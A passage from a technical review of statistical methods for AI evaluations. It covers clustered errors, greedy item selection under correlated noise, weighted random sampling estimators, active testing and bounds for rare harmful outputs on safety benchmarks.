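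De Silva and colleagues report a much higher correlation of 0.896, which would leave an effective sample of only about 130. That is hard to reconcile with their other results. With a correlation that high, the confidence intervals would be more than six times as wide, but they were 3.2 times as wide. Models would also get nearly every rule's questions all right or all wrong, but this happened for only 7.3 per cent of pairs of rule and model. The 0.896 may be the reliability of a rule's average score rather than the correlation between single questions. The widths of the intervals suggest an effective sample of about 500, a tenth of the nominal number. Even this smaller reduction affects comparisons between models. The p-value for the difference between the top two was 0.15 with questions as the units and 0.51 with rules.

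These are raw correlations, so a statistical model might explain part of them. How much remains after fitting an item response model depends on how well the model fits, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that methods for shortening benchmarks with such models rarely report fit. Its analysis found that several widely used subsets fit the model poorly, though poor fit can have causes other than residual correlation. Near-duplicate items are a particular danger because they can make each other look highly discriminating, and a selection rule that favours discrimination may then pick both.

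Published safety results seldom let readers check for clustering. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found none that reported how the scores depended on one another. One of them, the model card for Claude 2, reports that four of 328 prompts produced a harmful response, with five responses sampled per prompt. The five responses to a prompt form a cluster. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can estimate how often a prompt produces at least one harmful response in five samples, but not the share of responses that were harmful.

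### When one grader scores everything

Items scored by the same grader share that grader's errors, so the whole pool acts as one cluster. If a grader marks a fifth of the target's failures as passes, a true failure rate of 5 per cent comes out as 4 per cent, even if the evaluator runs every item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) isolates the error that comes from how a particular grader treats a particular model, and shows that only adding graders, not items, reduces it.

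Asking the same grader again is a poor substitute for asking an independent one. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one language model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on the VerifyBench data set. Different graders may also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models from seven families as graders and found that together they were equivalent to about two independent graders.

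No choice of items can solve this problem. The remaining methods deal with errors that only some of the items share.

### How correlated noise breaks the greedy guarantees

The 63 per cent guarantee for greedy D-optimal selection depends on independent noise. Alexanderian uses an example with three items to show that correlated noise can stop information gain from being submodular. Their feature vectors are (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The three parameters have independent priors with variance 1, and each item's noise has variance 1. The noise of items 2 and 3 has correlation ρ = ½, while item 1's noise is independent of both.

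The information gain from running item 2 is half the natural logarithm of a ratio. Its numerator is the variance of item 2's score given the earlier scores, and its denominator is the variance that would remain if the evaluator also knew the parameters:

| Items already run | Variance of item 2's score | Variance if parameters were known | Ratio | Gain from item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 1.00 | 3.75 | 0.661 |
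| 1 and 3 | 3.60 | 0.75 | 4.80 | 0.784 |

Running item 3 makes item 2's score slightly more predictable, which lowers the gain from running item 2. But it also reveals part of item 2's noise, which raises the gain by more. Setting the two gains equal and solving for ρ shows that the violation occurs when ρ is above 0.26 or below −0.45.

The example invalidates the proof of the guarantee, but greedy selection still finds the best pair when the budget is two. It picks items 2 and 3, in either order.

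*Near-Optimal Sparse Sensing for Gaussian Detection with Correlated Observations* (Coutino, Chepuri and Leus, 2017) gives an example where greedy selection fails. The example is about choosing sensors to detect a signal, but its objective, the signal-to-noise ratio, has the same formula as the precision (the reciprocal of the variance) of an estimated average. Its three sensors can therefore be treated as test items that all measure one failure rate. Item 3 has independent noise of variance 1. Items 1 and 2 are noisier, with variance 1/(1 − ρ²), but their errors have correlation −ρ and largely cancel.

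On its own, item 3 has a precision of 1 and each of the others has 1 − ρ², so greedy selection takes item 3 and then one of the others, for a precision of 2 − ρ². The best pair is items 1 and 2, which together have a precision of 2 + 2ρ. As ρ approaches 1, the greedy pair's precision falls to a quarter of the best pair's, so its variance is four times as large.

*Greedy Sensor Selection for Weighted Linear Least Squares Estimation under Correlated Noise* (Yamada, Saito and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which selecting more sensors can raise or lower the gain from adding another. The example has three sensors and one unknown parameter, so the D-optimal objective is the precision. Adding sensor 1 increases the precision by 0.0025 when only sensor 3 has been selected, but by 0.0450, eighteen times as much, when sensors 2 and 3 have both been selected. The gain from adding sensor 2 to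 sensor 1 is 1.29, and it falls to 0.80 if sensor 3 has also been selected.

Test items from the same passage or template usually have positively correlated errors, which cause less trouble. Suppose all items measure one failure rate with equal noise, and only items in the same cluster are correlated, with the same positive ρ. In units of one item's precision, n items from a cluster contribute

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

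Each further item from a cluster adds less than the one before. With ρ = 0.3, the second adds 0.54 and the tenth only 0.06. Contributions from different clusters add up, so greedy selection takes one item from each cluster before returning to any of them, and its set is the best possible at every budget. Greedy selection can do this only if the clusters are known.

### Treating shared errors as parameters

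A weaker form of the bound on greedy selection's variance can still hold when the noise is correlated. The following derivation extends Mussmann's bound and is not in any of these papers. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise across the pool, and split it as Σ = aI + S, where a is the variance of an independent part, I is the identity matrix and S is the covariance matrix of the shared part.

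1. Write the noise on item i as sᵢ + eᵢ. The shared parts sᵢ have covariance S, and the parts eᵢ are independent with variance a. This is possible for any a up to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.
2. Add the sᵢ to the list of unknown parameters, with prior covariance S. In the clustered case, one extra parameter per cluster is enough.
3. Only the eᵢ still count as noise. They are independent, so each item again adds its own separate term to the information matrix.
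4. The failure rate is still a weighted sum of the parameters. Each sᵢ has a weight of 1/N if it is part of the target's true behaviour on the pool. Its weight is 0 if it is a grading error, or if the evaluator wants the rate for a wider population.
5. The earlier bound holds for any weighted sum. The variance left by greedy selection is therefore at most 1/(1 − e^(−1/(1 + h))) times the smallest possible, where

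   h = largest value of (xᵢᵀRxᵢ + Sᵢᵢ) / a over the pool

The shared part has moved from the denominator of h to the numerator, so h is larger than before. In the earlier red-team pool, each item had a latent variance of 0.09 and a noise variance of 0.16. If a share ρ of that noise is common to all the items in a cluster, the bound becomes:

| ρ | Shared variance | Independent variance a | h | Largest ratio to the best variance |
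|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.56 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.112 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.096 | 0.064 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.016 | 14.6 | 16.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.158 | 0.0016 | 155 | 157 |

Moderate clustering therefore raises the bound only slightly, but the bound grows without limit as a goes to zero. For D-optimality, the same step restores the 63 per cent guarantee, but the guarantee now covers information about the enlarged list of parameters, much of which may be about the quirks of particular passages.

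Coutino and colleagues split the noise the same way but proved a different guarantee, which subtracts a loss that grows with the budget. They acknowledge that the guarantee can be very loose when the correlations are strong.

This bound holds only if greedy selection uses the true Σ. When noise variances are equal, a weaker guarantee requires only Σ's smallest eigenvalue, a, and its largest, b. For any set of items, the true variance of an estimated weighted sum of θ lies between its values under independent noise of variance a and of variance b, which differ by a factor of at most b/a. So the set that is best under independent noise of variance a has at most b/a times the variance of the set that is best under Σ. For clusters of 10 with ρ = 0.3, b/a is 3.7/0.7, or about 5.3. If greedy selection chooses the set, its own approximation factor also applies.

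Estimating Σ takes a lot of data. Yamada and colleagues chose 15 of 44,219 candidate locations for sensors measuring sea surface temperature. When greedy selection took the noise correlations into account, it spread the sensors out, and the error fell. In a further test, the benefit depended on how many past weekly maps were used to estimate the correlations, and 20 seemed too few. In a benchmark, each reference model corresponds to one map.

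### Limits on items per cluster

An evaluator who knows the clusters but not the correlations can limit the number of items from each cluster. If the limit is one, no two chosen items share a cluster error, so the formulas for independent noise apply for any value of ρ.

Greedy selection under such a limit skips items from clusters that are already full. For any monotone submodular objective f, it still guarantees at least 50 per cent of the best achievable value, down from 63 per cent without the limit. The proof is short when the budget allows exactly one item from each cluster. Let G be the greedy set and O the best set.

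- As in the proof of the 63 per cent guarantee, f(O) is at most f(G) plus the gains from adding each item of O to G separately.
- Pair each item of O with the greedy item from the same cluster. When greedy selection chose its item, the other was also available, so its gain was no larger. By diminishing returns, its gain after all of G is no larger either.
- The gains from the items of O therefore add up to at most the sum of the greedy gains, which is f(G). Hence f(O) ≤ 2f(G).

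Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in 1978 that the 50 per cent guarantee holds for all matroid constraints, which include any combination of cluster limits and an overall budget. The proof relies on diminishing returns, so it covers information gain but not the reduction in the failure rate's variance.

After choosing items this way, the evaluator must weight the results by cluster size. Suppose a pool has one template with 900 prompts, of which the target fails 2 per cent, and ten templates with ten prompts each, of which it fails half. The pool's failure rate is 6.8 per cent, but the expected unweighted average from one random prompt per template is about 46 per cent.

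Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, tested a related rule on 66 language models. They kept as many prompts as possible without keeping any two with similar text, and took a plain average of the scores. The table compares the errors of their recommended version, in percentage points, with those of random subsets of the same size. It also shows how often models had the same outcome on a discarded prompt and its nearest retained neighbour, compared with pairs matched only on category and difficulty:

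| Benchmark | Prompts kept | Error, no similar pairs | Error, random subset | Same outcome, neighbours | Same outcome, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| IFEval | 200 | 2.7 | 1.5 | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 332 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Random subsets were more accurate on all four benchmarks. Kjorvezir and colleagues explain that removing similar prompts changes the mix of categories and difficulty. The rule also seems to have had little redundancy to remove, since the last two columns show that prompts with similar text were hardly more alike in their results than the matched pairs. It is safer to base limits on a record of which items share a passage or template than on text similarity.

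### A submodular substitute

Another remedy is to replace the objective with one that is submodular even when the noise is correlated. The substitute that Coutino and colleagues propose is, up to a constant,

log(precision) + log det(I + S_A / a)

where S_A is the part of S that belongs to the chosen items. The second term rewards sets whose shared errors differ from one another. Greedy selection gets at least 63 per cent of the best value of this substitute, which is not a guarantee about the precision itself.

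In the three-sensor example, all the sensors tie at the first step under the substitute. If the algorithm breaks ties at random, the average precision approaches three quarters of the best as ρ approaches 1, compared with one quarter for ordinary greedy selection. In a larger example with 200 sensors, the substitute reached the maximum precision with half of them, while ordinary greedy selection needed them all. But ordinary greedy selection did better with randomly generated covariance matrices. The two methods share most of their calculations, so an evaluator can run both and keep the set with the higher precision.

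### Standard errors that allow for clusters

An evaluator can also leave the selection alone and correct the reported uncertainty. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends doesn't require knowing ρ. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the differences within each cluster, squares each cluster's total and sums the squares:

SE = (1/k) × √[Σ (sum of yᵢ − ȳ within the cluster)², over all clusters]

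For example, suppose a target fails five of 100 items drawn from ten clusters of ten. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points regardless of which clusters the failures are in. If all five are in one cluster, the clustered standard error is 4.7 points. If they are in five different clusters, it is 1.6 points.

With only ten clusters, both of those figures are unreliable. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters and warns that with 11 to 20, tests designed to have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate actually have rates of 8 to 12 per cent. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) instead recommends a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

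A similar option is to fit a model with a random shift for each cluster. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), this approach agrees with the clustered standard error when every cluster has the same internal correlation. When questions are much more repetitive in some passages than in others, the model averages over the differences, while the clustered formula still estimates the right variance.

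The clustered formula assumes that the clusters are a random sample from a much larger population. For a fixed pool, it overstates the uncertainty when the sample covers many of the pool's clusters. An evaluator who has run all 2,500 MGSM items knows the failure rate on those items, apart from run-to-run variation, but the formula still gives a standard error of 1.6 points because it measures uncertainty about the wider population of such problems. The formula also doesn't account for the bias of a set that an algorithm picked for its predicted usefulness, since that set is not a random sample.

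## Random selection with correction, and rare failures

Drawing items at random gives an unbiased estimate without any assumptions about the target. The draw need not be uniform, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

Suppose item i enters the sample with probability πᵢ, independently of the other items, and the probabilities add up to the budget k. The evaluator divides each observed score by its item's probability:

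F̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, over the items in the sample

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Item i contributes yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its average contribution is yᵢ, and the average of F̂ is exactly F. This holds however badly the evaluator chose the probabilities. The same correction doesn't work for a greedily chosen subset, because no weighting can make up for items that had no chance of selection.

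### The best probabilities

The choice of probabilities does affect the variance, which is

(1/N²) Σ yᵢ²(1/πᵢ − 1), over all items in the pool

The evaluator doesn't know yᵢ in advance but may have an estimate pᵢ of the chance that the target fails item i. For scores of 0 and 1, pᵢ is also the expected value of yᵢ², so the part to minimise is Σ pᵢ/πᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ √pᵢ)² ≤ (Σ pᵢ/πᵢ) × (Σ πᵢ) = k × Σ pᵢ/πᵢ

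The two sides are equal only when πᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. An item that is four times as likely to fail should therefore have twice the chance of selection.

Reliable estimates for single items are hard to get, so evaluators often sort the pool into groups, or strata, and draw at random within each. Let stratum h contain a share W_h of the pool, and let its scores have standard deviation σ_h. If the evaluator runs k_h items from each stratum and weights the stratum averages by W_h, the variance of the resulting estimate is Σ W_h²σ_h²/k_h, apart from the finite-pool correction. The same inequality shows that the best k_h is proportional to W_hσ_h, a rule called Neyman allocation after the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

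Take a pool of 10,000 items with a failure rate of 5 per cent, as in the first worked case. Suppose that 9,000 of the items are easy and the target fails 1 per cent of them, while the other 1,000 are hard and it fails 41 per cent. The standard deviations are 0.0995 and 0.492, so W_hσ_h is 0.0896 for the easy stratum and 0.0492 for the hard one. With a budget of 100:

| Method | Easy items | Hard items | Standard error |
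|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | About 90 | About 10 | 2.2 points |
| Strata in proportion to size | 90 | 10 | 1.8 points |
| Neyman allocation | 65 | 35 | 1.4 points |

A uniform draw would need about 250 items to match the last row. The evaluator has to guess the standard deviations, and a wrong guess makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. If the target failed 5 per cent of each kind, the 65/35 split would have a standard error of 2.5 points, slightly larger than the uniform draw's.

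Neyman allocation and c-optimality divide the items among strata in the same way when the parameters are the strata's failure rates. The 8/2 split in the earlier example with two item types is the Neyman allocation, rounded to whole items.

### Correcting predictions with sampled errors

An evaluator with a prediction fᵢ for every item can use it in the estimate as well as in the draw. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) averages the predictions over the whole pool, then corrects that average with the errors found in the sample:

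F̂ = (1/N) × [Σ fᵢ over the pool + Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ over the sample]

The correction has the same form as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, with prediction errors in place of scores. On average it equals the total prediction error over the pool, so F̂ is unbiased however inaccurate the predictions are. The only restriction is that fᵢ and πᵢ must not depend on the score they are combined with in the correction, but they may depend on scores from earlier draws.

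The first section had an example in which an evaluator inferred failures on items A and B and passes on C and D, when the target failed only A. The inferred failure rate was 0.50 and the true rate 0.25. Suppose the evaluator treats those inferences as predictions and draws a single item to check them. Only B has a prediction error, so the result depends on how likely B is to be drawn:

| Chance of drawing B | Estimate if B is drawn | Estimate otherwise | Average estimate | Standard error |
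|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | −2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The average estimate is right in every row. But when the evaluator gives an item with a large error a small chance of being selected, most draws miss the error and the rest overcorrect for it, sometimes producing an impossible value.

The best sampling probabilities follow from the earlier derivation, with the squared prediction error in place of yᵢ². In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) set πᵢ proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. If fᵢ equals the true chance of failure pᵢ, that square root is √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), which is largest when pᵢ = 0.5. An item that fails half the time should be about five times as likely to be sampled as one that fails 1 per cent of the time.

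### Tests on language models

Active testing applies these ideas when labels (the correct answers needed for scoring) are expensive. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a second language model, the surrogate, to predict the target's loss on each item. They then drew items one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the predicted loss. The m-th item drawn gets the weight

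1 + (N − k)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

where qₘ was its probability at that draw. The weight is 1 if the draw was uniform over the remaining items, and smaller if the item was more likely than that to be drawn.

Active testing reduced squared error by a median of 32 per cent relative to uniform sampling on four text-classification data sets, with versions of Llama 2 as targets. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target with 70 billion. Most of these tests reduced the number of labels needed, not the number of runs of the target model. In a variant where the labels were already known and the aim was to save runs, active testing beat uniform sampling on three data sets and roughly matched it on the fourth. All the tests estimated average logarithmic loss, which depends on the target's confidence, rather than a failure rate.

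Berrada and colleagues also tried an estimator that uses the surrogate's predictions without correcting them, and it usually did much worse. Their own method failed when they used a 70-billion-parameter surrogate to guide the test of a similar target on film reviews, because mislabelled reviews looked like large errors. Of the 45 reviews with the highest losses, 75 per cent had the wrong label, and removing high-loss reviews solved the problem.

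Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that weighting items individually did not work for models that write out their answers. The method of Berrada and colleagues did no better than uniform sampling with either of two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty. Liu and colleagues attribute this to items on which the surrogate is confident and the target is not. These items are unlikely to be selected, so when one is, its weight dominates the estimate.

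Their alternative has the surrogate answer every question ten times and sorts the questions into five strata by how much the answers vary. It then allocates the budget in proportion to

N_h × [√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75]

where N_h is the number of questions in the stratum and p_h is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root stands in for the unknown σ_h. Since it can't exceed 0.5, no stratum is sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another, apart from rounding. That keeps the weights stable but limits the possible gain. In the example above, true Neyman allocation samples the hard stratum at almost five times the rate of the easy one.

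With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28 per cent lower than with uniform sampling. This table shows how many labels each method needed for the same squared error:

| Benchmark | Uniform sampling | Approximate Neyman | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9 per cent. Better guesses of σ_h would hardly have helped. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, the method's squared error averaged 83.7 per cent of uniform sampling's, and using the target's true standard deviations lowered this only to 82.8 per cent. The method makes sense only when labels or target runs cost far more than surrogate runs. On MMLU-Pro it saved 74 labels, but the surrogate had to answer 12,032 questions ten times each.

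Past results can take the place of a surrogate. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) fitted a statistical model to the scores of about 2,200 language models and used its predictions in an AIPW estimator for 2,200 later ones. With complete past results, they report confidence intervals as narrow as uniform sampling would give with four to five times as many questions. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95 per cent of the time. When a benchmark had no past results and they transferred information from another benchmark, the largest gain was a factor of 1.32.

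These gains are partly due to a weak baseline. The formula for their uniform baseline divides the number of correct answers by the planned sample size, even though the actual size varies from draw to draw. This makes the baseline's variance 1/(1 − accuracy) times that of the plain average of a fixed-size sample. At an accuracy of 50 per cent, switching to the plain average would alone give a twofold gain. At 30 per cent it would give a 1.4-fold gain, which is more than the best result without past data. The comparison with stronger baselines, which used each question's past average, is more informative. Against these, the gain with complete past results was 1.8 to 2.4.

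The intervals also rely on a normal approximation, which is accurate only for large samples. Wu and colleagues tried a standard bound that holds at any sample size. With 1,200 questions, its 95 per cent interval extended 157 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

### Limiting the damage from bad probabilities

A simple safeguard is to mix the chosen probabilities with uniform ones. If a share τ of the mixture is uniform, no item's probability is below τ times its uniform value. The variance is then at most about 1/τ times what uniform sampling would give with the same predictions, as long as the budget is a small part of the pool. This limit is about twice the uniform-sampling variance for τ = 0.5 and 20 times for τ = 0.05.

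Li and colleagues use data to choose how to mix active and uniform sampling. They raise the active probabilities to the power 1 − ρ, multiply them by the uniform probabilities raised to the power ρ, and rescale the result to fit the budget. Sampling is fully active at ρ = 0 and uniform at ρ = 1. The method estimates the squared prediction error for each item, then picks the ρ that gives the smallest worst-case variance over a range of possible errors in those estimates.

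According to their abstract, the result is never worse than uniform sampling. The theorem behind this claim guarantees only that the variance is no larger than with either uniform or active sampling in the limit of large samples, if the estimate of ρ converges to the best value. It does not rule out a worse result with a small budget, although in their experiments the method was essentially never worse. The experiments used opinion surveys, census data and text annotation, not benchmarks. In the annotation tasks, they set the active sampling probabilities from GPT-4o's stated confidence, and its overconfidence often made plain active sampling very imprecise. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same weakness by learning a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into probabilities.

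### What random selection gives up

If the statistical model is right, a deterministic set can be more precise than a random one. In the earlier pool of harmful and harmless requests, greedy selection with a budget of 100 runs 50 of each kind and has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points under the prior. The plain average of 100 random items has a standard error of 4.9 points, partly because the draw may contain too many of one kind. Drawing 50 at random from each kind reduces the error to 4.0 points, so balancing the draw removes most of the difference, and the rest comes from the prior.

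Random selection also lacks the search guarantees, since a particular draw may be far from the best set. A fixed subset lets everyone run the same items and compare results.

But a fixed subset chosen for one purpose can work poorly for another. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloCosm*, tested five selection methods on 15 benchmark configurations that score models on several metrics, such as accuracy and style. They used each method to choose a fifth of the items to reproduce one metric, then estimated the other metrics from those items. Depending on the method, the chosen subsets did worse than random ones of the same size in 70.5 to 97.7 per cent of comparisons.

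### Hard items and the distribution of use

Red-team suites often consist of prompts that caused earlier models to fail, so a model's raw failure rate on them is a poor estimate of how often it fails in use. Reweighting can fix this only if the evaluator specifies the distribution of real requests. Let P(i) be the share of real requests that resemble item i, and Q(i) the probability that the evaluator draws item i. Importance sampling estimates the failure rate under P by averaging yᵢP(i)/Q(i) over the draws.

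Suppose the evaluator of the two-stratum pool draws half the items from the hard stratum. The expected raw failure rate is 21 per cent. Weighting easy items by 1.8 and hard ones by 0.2 corrects this to 5 per cent. If only 1 per cent of real requests were hard, the weights would be 1.98 and 0.02, and the same runs would give 1.4 per cent. Neither estimate can be computed for prompts that an attacker wrote one after another until something worked, because those prompts have no known Q.

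Kaur shows that without an assumption linking P and Q, a clean result on test prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. All the failures could come from requests that are common in use but almost absent from the test. Kaur compared two red-team benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had a text similarity score of 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the user queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

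### When no failures turn up

If a target passes every item in a sample, the usual standard error is zero, which is no guide to how high the failure rate could be. An upper limit comes from asking which rates would make a clean result unlikely. With k independent trials and a failure rate p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 100 trials the 95 per cent upper limit is about 3 per cent. For a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, Kaur gives 0.57 per cent.

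The limit applies to the distribution the evaluator drew the prompts from. If that distribution was Q, the limit for P is 3/k times the largest weight P(i)/Q(i), or 5.4/k for the even split above. The trials must also be independent. When an expert tries a hundred prompts and bases each one on the previous response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

Kaur's paper, from July 2026, also calculates how often an unsafe model would pass. A model with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent has a 59 per cent chance of giving no harmful responses to 520 prompts. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent takes about 300 prompts if the harm rate is 1 per cent, 3,000 if it is 0.1 per cent and 30,000 if it is 0.01 per cent. Comparing two models is harder. If one fails 1 per cent of the time and the other 0.5 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

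So existing benchmarks can provide some useful evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones. Finding no harmful responses on 520 prompts raises the odds of a 0.5 per cent harm rate relative to a 1 per cent rate by a factor of 14. The same result raises the odds of a 0.05 per cent rate relative to a 0.1 per cent rate by a factor of only 1.3.

Red-teaming can be an alternative to running more prompts. In an invented example, Kaur considers a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses, at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. However, a developer has to measure those success rates by trying the campaign on some models already known to be safe and others known to be unsafe.

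### Importance sampling for near-perfect models

Importance sampling can also reduce the number of test runs needed to measure rare failures. If a model always fails the same inputs, the ideal Q contains only those inputs, in proportion to how common they are under P. Every draw would then give a weighted score of exactly F. An evaluator can't construct this Q without already knowing which inputs fail, but can try to approach it step by step.

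In May 2026, Kim, Gu and colleagues did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* with nine templates for school mathematics problems. Changing the names and numbers gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Three small models answered them, and a majority vote over several answers decided each result. The failures clustered strongly. On one template, 82 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

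Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw versions of the problem uniformly and run the model on them.
2. Make the names and numbers that appear in the failures more likely in the next draw.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds.
4. Mix the learned distribution with the uniform one, so that no weight becomes too large, and estimate the failure rate with importance weights.

The procedure did best with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. Across the 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes, with a tenth of the final mixture uniform, the median gain was just under threefold, and only six gains were more than tenfold. Kim and colleagues also picked the best number of learning runs for each case after seeing the results, which an evaluator with a new model could not do.

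The estimates separated models that a normal benchmark would score the same. On one template, the failure rates were 0.025 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Other work applies the same idea to measure how often a single prompt produces a harmful answer over repeated runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew answers from a version of the model altered to make harmful ones more likely, then reweighted them. Using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, they matched the estimates from plain repeated sampling. They also found that many prompts that look safe after one run produce a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 runs, so running each item once can miss this risk.

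The danger is again a Q that gives too little probability to some of the failures. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the weights can then become extremely large and the estimate can collapse, even though the sample contains more failures than before. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate Q by sampling only from the original model and shifting the budget towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

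### Why past passes teach so little

All these methods need failures to learn from. In Kim and colleagues' procedure, a round without failures leaves Q unchanged. With a failure rate of one in 100,000, a round of 10,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of producing no failures. Kim and colleagues report gains only for model-template pairs with enough failures to measure.

A table of reference models has the same problem. Suppose 50 reference models have run a pool of 10,000 items, and each model has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing any given item. About 500 of the 500,000 scores would be failures. About 9,500 items would show no failures, and a variance-minimising rule that used their estimated variance of zero without adjustment would never run them. It would run only the other 490 or so, which are no more likely to produce a failure. About 12 items would show two or more failures by chance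 alone and look especially informative.

The best design for this pool is a uniform draw, since every item has the same risk. Unequal probabilities help only when some items are much riskier than others. If all the failures came from one hundredth of the pool, and items there failed only occasionally, the best probabilities would give about 1/100 of the variance of a uniform draw. But the evaluator would need to know which hundredth it is, and can't learn that from a table of passes.

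Unbiasedness helps little when failures are rare and the predictive model misses them. Suppose a target fails 20 items in a pool of 10,000, a rate of 0.2 per cent, and the model predicts with high confidence that it will pass all 20. The evaluator runs about 250 items and gives each of these 20 a 1.25 per cent chance of selection, half the uniform chance. About 78 per cent of samples contain none of the failures and give an estimate near zero with a very small standard error. In the other samples, each selected failure counts as 80 items, so the estimate is at least 0.8 per cent. The estimates average 0.2 per cent across samples, but no single sample gives an estimate close to that.

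Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found a similar effect in credit card fraud data. Only 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent, and the predictive model gave 39 of those a fraud probability below 1 per cent. When 2.5 per cent of the transactions were checked, the three methods that used predictions to guide selection produced 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true rate only 63 to 82 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without those 39 cases produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow. Uniform sampling would find only five or six frauds on average with the same number of checks, but its intervals contained the true rate 92 per cent of the time.

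## When the tested model differs from earlier models or changes

Methods that learn from past results assume that the target model behaves like the models that produced those results, and that its behavior stays the same during and after the test. The first assumption often fails for new models. The second fails if the provider updates the model after the test, or if the model's answers depend on earlier items.

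### Targets that beat every reference model

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test of the first assumption. For each of their 19 benchmarks, they collected full results for at least 84 models. In one arrangement, a random three quarters of the models served as references and the rest as targets. In the other, the references were the weaker half of the models and the targets were the top 30 per cent. They repeated each experiment 100 times. These are the average errors in percentage points:

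| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Random items, principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Lasso (regression that also picks the items) | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
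| Subset optimised by gradient descent, regression | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Cluster centres, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Cluster centres, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Cluster centres, IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Cluster centres, IRT and weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

Regression on randomly chosen items did well when the tested model was similar to earlier models, but for stronger models its error was three times that of the plain average. Running four times as many items hardly reduced this error, because most of it was bias.

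An invented example shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose the reference models' failure rates average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. At that rate, the average of a random sample of 50 items has a standard error of about 7.1 points. For targets that resemble the reference models, the best linear estimate moves a third of the way from 50 per cent to the sample's average, since 5²/(5² + 7.07²) = 1/3. This reduces the typical error from 7.1 to 4.1 points. But if a new target fails 20 per cent of the items, the estimate will average 40 per cent. The plain sample average would have no bias and a standard error of 5.7 points.

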